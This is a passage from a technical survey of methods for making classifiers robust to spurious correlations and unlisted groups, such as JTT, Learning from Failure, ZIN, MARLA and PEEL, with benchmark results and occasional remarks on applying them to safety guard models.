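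The CivilComments error set also mixed the worst group with others. It contained 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, which were the worst group, and nearly the same share of the toxic comments about every other identity, but almost no non-toxic comments. The reported ratios imply that the set held about 30,400 comments, close to the 30,515 toxic comments in the training data. The reference model had evidently classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so JTT was in effect giving extra weight to the toxic class. That would explain why plain class balancing performed equally well, and it resembles what happened to EIIL on the same dataset.

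An error set therefore mixes examples from different groups, and upweighting it doesn't require identifying any of them. Someone who read through the Waterbirds error set would probably conclude that the model has trouble with waterbirds. On MultiNLI, only 2.2% of the error set belonged to the worst group. A developer who upweights errors when training a guard model might improve its handling of an unlisted attack class without learning that the class exists. The developer then couldn't write more examples of that class or measure whether the next version still catches it.

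### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) also uses one model's difficulties to guide another, but trains the two side by side. In its first experiments, a misleading feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the right one. The images showed digits in ten colors, and 99% of the images of each digit had its usual color. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set without that link, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the color scored 99.97%, although the digit's shape was just as strong a false clue.

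During training, the loss on digits with the usual color quickly fell to near zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only after the network had fitted the other digits. JTT exploits this pattern by stopping training early.

Nam and colleagues instead train one network to be as biased as possible, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual logarithmic loss, this one multiplies each example's influence by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example at p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence and one at p = 0.01 keeps 10%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples that it already gets right, which strengthens its early bias. The second network, the one they want to use, trains on the same examples with these weights:

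W = loss_B / (loss_B + loss_D)

loss_B is the biased network's loss on the example and loss_D is the second network's. An exception has a high loss_B, so its weight is close to 1. An example that fits the bias has a low loss_B and a small weight.

The deliberate bias was essential. The full method scored 74.0% on the digits, but when Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the ordinary loss, the second network scored 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. An ordinary network partly learns the digits as well as the colors, so its losses identify the exceptions less reliably. The method also helped on photographs of six actions, each in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall. Accuracy on test photos taken in other places rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

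In tests by Liu and colleagues, Learning from Failure had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MultiNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments, lower than JTT on all four datasets. They suspect that updating two networks in alternation makes training unstable. Learning from Failure was also more sensitive to tuning than JTT. With settings chosen for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA.

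### CVaR DRO

Another relative needs no reference model. CVaR DRO, named after a measure of financial risk called conditional value at risk, trains on whichever examples currently have the highest loss:

minimize over θ: the average of ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over the fraction α of examples where it is highest

Unlike JTT, this objective guarantees a limit on the training loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, including groups that nobody has named. No such group can have a higher average loss than the hardest fraction α of all examples, so lowering the average loss on those examples lowers the limit for every group of that size.

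The method improved worst-group accuracy only modestly on three of the four datasets, although its guarantee seems ideal for unlisted groups. Liu and colleagues measured 75.9% on Waterbirds, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It gained more on CelebA, reaching 64.4%, but was still far behind JTT. Because the guarantee covers every possible group, the method puts much of its weight on hard examples that have nothing in common. On Waterbirds, where the best α was 0.2, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the hardest examples, and at times the method upweighted only 20% of that group.

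The set also keeps changing, and a further experiment suggests that this does much of the damage. The researchers modified JTT to recompute its error set from the final model's current mistakes every K epochs:

| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |

Updating the error set frequently lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while updating it every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm. A likely explanation is that the model soon learns the upweighted images, which then leave the error set and lose their extra weight before the model has stopped relying on the background. With a fixed set, these images keep their extra weight throughout training. Liu and colleagues offer no theory for this and list it as an open question.

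### Mislabeled examples as a false group

Kumar's argument that extra examples do little harm assumes that their labels are correct. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that an example can have a high loss either because it belongs to a neglected group or because someone labeled it wrongly. JTT can't distinguish the two cases, so it repeats the mislabeled examples along with those from neglected groups.

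Wrong training labels can severely reduce JTT's worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from the earlier work, in which researchers flipped a random share of the training labels. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with the original labels, 56.5% with 10% flipped, 6.0% with 20% and 2.7% with 30%. On CelebA, it fell from 82.2% to 15.1% over the same range.

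The group sizes may explain this. Flipping 10% of the labels turns about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land into apparent waterbirds on land, while only about 50 real waterbirds on land keep their correct label. A reference model that relies on the background classifies both kinds as landbirds, so both enter the error set. About seven in eight of the supposed waterbirds on land are then landbirds, and the second round of training repeats them all. The mislabeled landbirds form a false group, whose members look alike but count as errors only because their labels are wrong. With 20% flipped, there are about 700 mislabeled landbirds and 45 real waterbirds on land. The final model may then learn to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds, which would explain an accuracy far below 50%.

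In safety data, annotators' mistakes could also form a false group. If annotators often mark harmless questions about medication, for example, as harmful, those questions will look like a new attack class in a good guard model's error set. Upweighting the errors would then train the guard model to block those questions.

Oh and colleagues propose choosing examples by the reference model's uncertainty. Identifying a mistake requires the recorded label, which may be wrong, while uncertainty (a predicted probability near 50%) can be measured without it. For a simplified linear model, they prove that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among examples with high loss. A real network can memorize wrong labels or be overconfident, so they also train the reference model with a loss that is less sensitive to label errors.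 Their method, END, scored 82.8% on Waterbirds with the original labels and 81.8% with 30% of them flipped.

In October 2026, Jo and colleagues published a method, POTER, that uses neither mistakes nor uncertainty. It needs a reference set of validation examples with correct labels and known groups. In the standard Waterbirds test, this was 599 images of birds on mismatched backgrounds. A network pretrained on other images turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures are close together. POTER then treats the training images in each class as piles of sand and the reference images as holes, and computes the cheapest way to move the sand into the holes. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution gives each training image i a score fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The training weights follow from the scores:

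wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ / τ)

A low score produces a high weight, and the setting τ controls how much the weights differ. The researchers give each class the same total weight, cap the largest weights, and then train a single model in the ordinary way.

A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" now competes with real waterbirds on land to match the reference images. Its features are far from those of the reference images, so it gets a low weight. This competition matters because many training images can be close to the same few reference images. When Jo and colleagues replaced optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

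| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

The first two rows come from Oh and colleagues' experiments and the last from Jo and colleagues', so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. On CelebA, POTER fell from 90.4% to 78.2% over the same range. It also still worked when all the errors were in the rare groups. It scored 78.3% when 60% of the labels in the two mismatched Waterbirds groups were flipped, while a method that corrects labels by comparing neighboring images scored 7.5%.

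The results on text are less impressive. On CivilComments, POTER's score fell from 71.0% to 63.1% with 30% of the labels flipped, about the same as the 63.3% for an older method that upweights examples with high loss. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of toxic comments, which class balancing alone largely corrects.

POTER also relies on group labels, which JTT had removed from training, to resist wrong labels. A version with no group labels, which used the whole validation set as the reference, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds. But that validation set has each type of bird on land and water equally often, so it contains plenty of the rare combinations. The POTER paper leaves open what happens when a group is missing from the reference set. An unlisted attack class could easily be missing, and because POTER gives low weight to examples unlike the reference set, it might treat correctly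 labeled examples of the attack much as it treats labeling errors.

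## A colored-digit test in which environment inference picks the wrong feature

EIIL, JTT and Learning from Failure all treat what the first model learned as suspect. This works on the standard colored digits because the first model learns color, which is the spurious feature. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built a second colored-digit dataset with the same training statistics, but in which color is the feature to keep.

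### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 equally often, and an image's shape and color can each agree or disagree with it. Lin and colleagues describe two processes that could produce such images.

The shape-first process is the one used to create CMNIST. Shape, the invariant feature, determines the label, with 25% of the labels flipped. Color is then assigned to match the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

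In the color-first process, color is the invariant feature and determines the label, with 15% of the labels flipped. The shape then follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Now pool the two environments in equal parts. Under the shape-first process, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and color agrees 85% of the time on average. Since color depends only on the label, the probabilities multiply:

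- both agree: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only shape agrees: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only color agrees: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither agrees: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

Under the color-first process, color agrees 85% of the time and shape agrees 75% of the time on average, so the products are the same. The two processes differ only within the environments:

| Features that agree with the label | Shape-first, environments 1 and 2 | Color-first, environments 1 and 2 | Pooled, either process |
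|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 and 0.675 | 0.680 and 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape | 0.150 and 0.075 | 0.120 and 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only color | 0.200 and 0.225 | 0.170 and 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 and 0.025 | 0.030 and 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Someone with the environment labels can tell the processes apart by checking whether color's agreement with the label changes between environments. Without the environment labels, only the last column is available. The 10,000 digits in the earlier worked example have exactly these proportions, so they could have come from either process.

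### Results on MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues used the color-first process to make MCOLOR, a dataset of real digit images. In its test set, shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time, as color does in the CMNIST test set.

| Test accuracy | CMNIST (shape is invariant) | MCOLOR (color is invariant) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
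| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, close to the 75% that a model using only shape would get, so it apparently learned shape on both datasets. The reference model relies on color in both, so EIIL's split makes color look unreliable and the final model discards it. EIIL discards whatever feature the reference model learned, even if that feature is the right one to use.

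Ordinary training scored well on MCOLOR only because color happened to be the right feature there. It relied on color for the same reason as on CMNIST.

Creager and colleagues had already seen EIIL fail when they flipped fewer labels, but that changed the training data, and the ordinary model learned shape instead of color. In MCOLOR, the proportions in the training data are the same as in CMNIST, where EIIL succeeds, so a developer could not tell from the pooled data which case applies. At test time, a model that uses only shape can score 75% on CMNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one that uses only color can score 10% on CMNIST and 85% on MCOLOR.

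### What Theorem 1 rules out

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to other data. For any process that generates the pooled inputs and answers, there is another that generates exactly the same distribution but in which at least one of the original spurious features is invariant.

The proof swaps the features' roles. For the digits, start by drawing a color as often as it occurs in the data. Next, draw a label with the probabilities that the data show for that color, and then a shape with the probabilities that they show for that color and label. The result has the original distribution because of a basic rule of probability:

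P(color) · P(label | color) · P(shape | color, label) = P(color, label, shape)

Color now comes before the label, where shape used to be. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them with the spurious features.

The theorem shows that no method given only inputs and answers can be guaranteed to identify the invariant features regardless of which process produced them. More data of the same kind, a larger network or a better search would not help, because the two processes would still produce the same data.

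It does not rule out success when an added assumption favors one process over the other. Lin and colleagues believe such assumptions, like EIIL's need for a biased reference model, explain the gains reported for earlier methods. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly in future work.

The theorem also doesn't rule out using EIIL to find errors. On MCOLOR, EIIL can still separate the digits that the reference model gets wrong, but it would be a mistake to blame color for those errors, because they are the 15% of digits whose labels were flipped. Similarly, a developer can use a guard model's error set to see which requests it misclassifies, but can't tell from the error set alone whether the feature the model relies on is a shortcut. A person who reads the requests may be able to tell, because they know something about harm that is not in the labels.

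Later work has mostly accepted the result. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) cites it as a reason to avoid environments altogether. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In its example, both features agree with the label 80% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping them does not change the pooled distribution.

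Chen and colleagues then propose assuming that the same feature is the stronger clue in every environment, which they believe resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample without outside information. But color is the stronger clue in all four environments in the table above, so both processes satisfy this assumption and it doesn't distinguish between them.

Their method, GALA, still beat ordinary training on two artificial datasets where the spurious feature was the stronger clue, scoring 76.4% and 72.5% compared with 51.4% and 42.7%. Its guarantee also depends on an assumption about what a first model learned, namely that the model's correct and incorrect predictions separate the variations of the spurious feature.

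### Evidence that networks learn the spurious feature first

The best defense of EIIL and JTT is that networks often learn the spurious feature first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) note that JTT relies on this tendency without theoretical justification, and they prove that the tendency occurs in a small network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar use inputs that are long lists of entries, each 1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry is a shortcut that equals the answer in most examples. They show that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then hinders learning of the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. An error set taken at that point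 would contain almost exactly the exceptions, as JTT requires.

The full proof requires a correlation so extreme that the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, the shortcut still grows first, but the researchers have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule as well.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for the same early pattern in its simplified model:

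βˢ · (2α − 1) > βᶜ

βˢ is the strength of the spurious feature, βᶜ is the strength of the invariant one, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the answer. When the condition holds, there is an early period in which the expected loss is above log 2, the loss from a coin-toss guess, on every exception and below it on every other example. With α at 95%, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the invariant one. With α at 60%, it would have to be five times as strong.

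The same work measured a network's responses to Waterbirds images with the bird or the background cut out. For landbirds on land, the response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

These results don't show that easy features are always misleading. In MCOLOR, color is both easy to learn and right.

### Inferring environments from auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to give the method more than inputs and answers. Auxiliary information consists of recorded facts about an example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, uses these facts to divide the data into environments and trains the model at the same time:

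minimize over Φ and ω, maximize over ρ and ω₁, …, ω_K: R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ]

Φ extracts features from the input, and the classifier ω turns them into a prediction. R is the average loss on all the data. The function ρ uses an example's auxiliary information, Z, to assign the example to one or more of K environments (K is usually 2). Rₖ is the loss in environment k, and ωₖ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

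The bracket measures how much a classifier fitted to a single environment improves on the shared one. There is no improvement if Φ extracts only invariant features, because their relation to the answer is the same in every environment. A feature whose relation to the answer varies does allow an improvement, and ρ is chosen to divide the data so that this improvement is as large as possible.

This resembles EIIL's search, but ρ takes only the auxiliary information as input, so two photographs taken at the same time and place must get the same assignment, whatever their labels. EIIL can assign each example separately after comparing the prediction with the label.

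ZIN identifies the invariant features if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions. The first protects the invariant features, X_v:

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ

H is the uncertainty left about the answer Y once the quantities after the bar are known. So the auxiliary information must add nothing about the answer, given the invariant features.

The second condition exposes the spurious features. For each spurious feature X_s, there must be some ρ for which

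H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, with C greater than 0

At least one way of dividing the data by the auxiliary information must change how that feature relates to the answer. When both conditions hold and λ is in a suitable range, any set of features that includes a spurious one receives a large penalty, and any set that omits an invariant one predicts less accurately.

Lin and colleagues also prove that ZIN needs both conditions. If the first fails, the method drops some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. EIIL breaks the first condition because it assigns examples to environments freely. In MCOLOR, a digit's color and its EIIL environment together determine the label exactly, so color looks unstable even though it is the invariant feature.

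In a simulation, the spurious feature's reliability varied from north to south but not from east to west, and the invariant feature agreed with the answer 80% of the time. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% with the north–south coordinate. It fell to 16.8% with the east–west coordinate, which breaks the second condition, and to 58.9% when ρ received the inputs and answers instead of a location, which breaks the first.

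The guarantees cover choosing among separate features and learning linear combinations of them, but not the general nonlinear features that deep networks learn.

### Results on real data

In one test on real data, Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built up to 1950 to predict the prices of later ones, with the year of construction as auxiliary information. They had rescaled prices within each year, so the year alone was a weak predictor of the target. Mean squared error on the worst part of the test data was 0.48 for ZIN, 0.67 for ordinary training and 1.39 for EIIL. Giving EIIL the year as an additional input did not help; its error was 1.42. IRM with hand-made ten-year environments had an error of 0.68, so ZIN's inferred division was better than an obvious manual one.

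A second test used CelebA. The task was to predict whether a person is smiling, and gender was the spurious feature. ZIN had no gender labels, but it could use up to seven other annotations, such as eyeglasses, blond hair and high cheekbones.

| Method | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 50.5% |
| ZIN with one annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four annotations | 63.5% |
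| ZIN with seven annotations | 67.3% |
| IRM with gender labels | 75.0% |

So several loosely related facts can partly replace the missing label, but a single poorly chosen one may not help. However, smiling can make cheekbones look higher, so this annotation may not fully meet the first condition.

The choice of auxiliary information also mattered when Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, training outside Africa and testing in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location and 62.5% with climate. Climate breaks the first condition because it helps determine what grows in a place. Ordinary training scored 58.3%. EIIL scored 64.8%, better than ZIN with climate, and they suspect that its reference model had learned the spurious feature as intended.

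Checking the first condition is difficult in practice because it requires some knowledge of which features are invariant. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this by searching the input for a part that is statistically independent of the answer, which anyone can test. Under standard assumptions about cause and effect, such a part can't be a consequence of the answer, so it adds no information about the answer once the answer's direct causes are known. Their method, TIVA, uses that part as the auxiliary information.

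This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because TIVA assumes that the input contains such a part and that the part reveals variation in every spurious feature. The colored-digit example has no such part, since shape and color are its only features and both are related to the label.

### Environment diversity

Even true environment labels are of little use if the environments are too alike. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how different the environments need to be. In its main model, each spurious feature is a multiple of the answer plus random noise, and the multiples can change from one environment to another. If the multiples are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features.

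Differences in one spurious feature don't expose the others, either. Zhou and colleagues prove that differences between environments are sufficient if they cover every direction in which the spurious features can vary. Covering 10 independent directions takes at least 11 environments, though fewer can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

The amount of data matters too. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

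k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number of invariant ones, |E| is the number of environments, and γ measures how far the environments differ in their spurious features. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. The researchers also construct cases in which a slow, exhaustive search would find the invariant feature but no fast algorithm could, if an unproved assumption about computational hardness is true.

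In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% (about chance) to 100%. The evidence from image data is weaker. On colored digits, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84% as γ rose from 0 to 0.8, but ordinary training's also rose, from 54% to 76%. Ordinary training ignores environment labels, so most of IRM's improvement probably came from the more varied data rather than from its use of the environments. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers varied the strength of the bias as a stand-in for diversity, which doesn't test the condition directly.

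Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating diversity before blaming the algorithm. If diversity is low, they recommend collecting data from different environments instead of more data from similar ones. For a guard model, requests from another period or group of users could help more than a larger sample from the same source, but only if the suspected shortcut has a different relation to harm in those requests.

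## Tuning these methods when the validation groups are unknown too

JTT performs poorly when tuned for average accuracy, which shows how much the choice of settings matters. Researchers usually choose settings for methods such as JTT and EIIL by measuring worst-group accuracy on group-labeled validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison uses group labels to select the final model, including methods that train without them.

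The validation labels therefore act as a hidden list of groups. Suppose a developer is choosing between two settings for a guard model. The first catches 90% of role-play attacks, 88% of encoded attacks and 30% of an attack class that nobody has listed. The second catches 87%, 86% and 75% of the same three classes. If the validation labels cover only role-play and encoding, the developer will pick the first setting because its worst listed group scores 88%, compared with 86% for the second, even though the second does 45 percentage points better on the unlisted class.

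Even with a complete list of groups, tuning can select the wrong setting if some groups have few validation examples. In one CelebA experiment, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the setting with the best validation score was not the best on test data, which it attributes to having too few rare-group examples. For a group with 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about nine percentage points, more than the difference between many of these methods.

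### What can happen to an omitted group

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations that assume every relevant group is known. Their examples come from medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the patient groups that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections, so a model tuned for groups from the first months could fail on later ones.

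They also prove that any population of two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission from Group DRO's list has one of two consequences. Either the ordinary model is already optimal for the listed groups, so Group DRO has nothing to improve, or some Group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary model does. This is because ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the whole population, so a model with different group losses must do worse on at least one group. The result doesn't imply that every group would do worse if omitted.

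In a simulation with twelve settings, Group DRO lowered accuracy on the omitted group by 6 to 40 points. When there was one listed group and the omitted group was a fifth of its size, accuracy on the omitted group was 84.9% with ordinary training and 49.1% with Group DRO. The simulation is close to a worst case because the researchers made the feature that helps on the listed groups misleading on the omitted one, and their version of Group DRO gave the omitted group's examples no weight.

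### Rank-constrained adaptation

Their own method, MARLA, makes a small correction to an ordinary model. It trains that model on 80% of the training data and uses the remaining 20% to find out where the model is weak. Each of these held-out examples gets a weight:

μᵢ = exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(1 − pⱼ))

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ controls how much the weights differ. With γ = 8, an example with pᵢ = 0.10 weighs more than 1,200 times as much as one with pᵢ = 0.99.

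The network represents each input as a long list of numbers, its features. MARLA finds the k directions in which the features of the weighted examples vary most, then learns a correction that can use only those directions:

new scores = f(x) + Aᵀ Vᵀ e(x)

f(x) holds the original model's score for each class, e(x) holds the features, and V holds the k directions. A is a table with k numbers per class and is the only part that MARLA trains. It starts at zero, so the corrected model is at first identical to the original. On Waterbirds the researchers tried k = 4, 16 and 32, which means at most 64 trainable numbers.

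The idea is that an unlisted group's errors share a direction, unlike scattered errors, and some evidence supports this. On Waterbirds, the group with the most errors received 12.7 times the weight its size would give it. Worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with MARLA's directions, 76.6% with directions computed without the weights and 64.7% with random ones. Retraining the whole final layer, with no limit on directions, gave 82.0%.

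### Results with none, some or all of the groups

When validation examples have no group labels, Gourabathina and colleagues choose settings by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model gets wrong most often. This needs only the ordinary class labels, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". The last column of the table shows the results when every validation example has a group label.

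| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | JTT, no group labels | MARLA, no group labels | MARLA, all validation groups labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 72.1% | 72.1% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
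| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 67.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

MARLA lost at most about two points without the group labels, while JTT fell below ordinary training on four of the seven datasets.

The Waterbirds figure probably overstates how well the method works, because that validation set is balanced between land and water. Suppose a model is right about 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. If half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, its accuracy on waterbirds is 77.5%, and worst-class accuracy reveals the problem. If only 5% are on land, as in the training data, its accuracy on waterbirds is 93%, and worst-class accuracy barely shows the problem. The large gain on CelebA is better evidence, because CelebA keeps its original split.

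The experiments with partial knowledge come closest to the problem of unlisted groups. For CivilComments, the researchers revealed one identity at a time. When that identity was "Muslim", the four known groups were toxic and non-toxic comments that did or did not mention Muslims. Every method trained on all the comments but could use only these four groups for tuning, and for training if it needed group labels. The researchers then tested each method on all sixteen groups. For the medical datasets, they revealed one attribute, such as race, and tested on combinations, such as race and gender.

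With only "Muslim" revealed, worst-group accuracy was 48.0% for ordinary training, 57.6% for JTT, 63.3% for Group DRO and 65.2% for MARLA. With "Black" revealed, Group DRO (66.7%) and IRM (67.0%) narrowly beat MARLA (66.1%). MARLA came first in six of the nine such experiments.

MARLA's CivilComments scores here are lower than the 71.6% it reached with no group labels, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary model also scored lower here (48.0%, compared with 63.2% in the other experiments). The difference in MARLA's scores therefore isn't good evidence that an incomplete list is worse than none.

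The withheld groups were also fairly similar to the revealed ones. On CivilComments, an ordinary model tends to perform poorly on toxic comments whichever identity they mention, so tuning for one identity can help with the others. An unlisted attack class may have much less in common with the listed ones. A developer could test whether tuning still helps in that case by hiding one known attack class during tuning, preferably the one least like the rest, and measuring how well the chosen model performs on it.

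MARLA has limits that matter for safety data. It assumes that the held-out data contains examples of the failure, that a few directions capture the failure, and that the network's features already contain the information needed to correct it. Like JTT, it can also give too much weight to mislabeled or poisoned examples.

### Testing a suspected shortcut by editing the input

A different approach is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the model's output changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) does this with a method called PEEL. To test whether a bird classifier relies on the background, PEEL replaces the background and keeps the bird. If the output changes more than it does after harmless edits, PEEL retrains the model on images with random backgrounds. An automatic validator must check that each edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

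Removing one shortcut can harm a group, and Alavi's main theorem gives the exact condition in a simplified linear model. Each feature raises or lowers the score for the correct answer by an amount that depends on how strongly the model relies on that feature. The real feature raises the score, while a shortcut raises or lowers it depending on the example. The model is right when the total score is positive. Removing a shortcut therefore turns a group from right to wrong if the shortcut was adding at least as much as the group's total score.

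Suppose the bird's shape has a vote of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 4. For images where only the watermark misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Removing the background shortcut changes this total to 2 − 4 = −2, and the model is wrong. For images where both shortcuts mislead, the total improves from −5 to −2. Removing a shortcut can therefore lower a particular group's accuracy, but the theorem implies that it never lowers worst-group accuracy over all combinations of shortcuts.

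Alavi found the same pattern in real photographs after adding a watermark as a second shortcut to Waterbirds. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and removing both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. In another experiment, with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on groups where only the other four were misleading. So a developer who fixes a guard model's known shortcuts may make it worse at detecting some unlisted attacks, and a validation set without those attacks will not show the decline.

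Errors by the validator can also lower accuracy sharply. Alavi simulated them by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label. When 5% of the edited images had this error and the method covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### MD-PEEL and the list of edits

PEEL needs a list of edits to try. A version called MD-PEEL proposes them from the model's mistakes:

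1. It collects held-out images that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, and training images that the model gets right with high confidence.
2. One AI model captions both sets, and another scores how strongly each image matches words from the captions. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "waterfront scenes".
3. For each hypothesis, MD-PEEL edits images to add or remove the suspected feature and measures the change in the classifier's output.
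4. It retrains the classifier on images in which the confirmed features vary at random.

Alavi ran this with fixed settings, kept the model from the last epoch, and used no group labels. In the table, "known edits" are exact operations he built for each benchmark, such as swapping the background. "Generated edits" come from an image-editing model. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains a network's last layer on validation data with equal numbers from each labeled group. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object.

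| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | MD-PEEL, known edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | DFR, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |

The results with known edits are better than DFR's, but they depend on another hidden list. The library contained only the operations that change each benchmark's own shortcuts, so the language model just had to choose among them. The generated edits are the fairer test of discovery. They helped on three of these four datasets, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits, depending on the dataset, changed the type of background as intended.

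The confirmation step was weak at first, too. In the first round, it rejected none of 89 testable hypotheses and confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one lake with another. This happened because the comparison edits (slight blurring and brightness changes) were too mild. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison instead, the false confirmations disappeared and the first-round confirmations stayed the same.

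MD-PEEL did less well on text. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, it confirmed only features of style. Accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult examples was 59.0% with ordinary training, 62.8% with MD-PEEL and 64.7% when Alavi trained on all twelve available kinds of rewriting. For a guard model, then, varying training requests in every available way may work at least as well as trying to find out which variations matter.

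### Latent groups and inferred environments

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses groups inferred from a model's errors for tuning as well as training. The method trains a network briefly, then splits each class into an "easy" branch of examples the network got right and a "hard" branch of examples it got wrong. It then trains a separate output for each branch and can repeat the split. At test time, the output with the highest score determines both the class and the branch.

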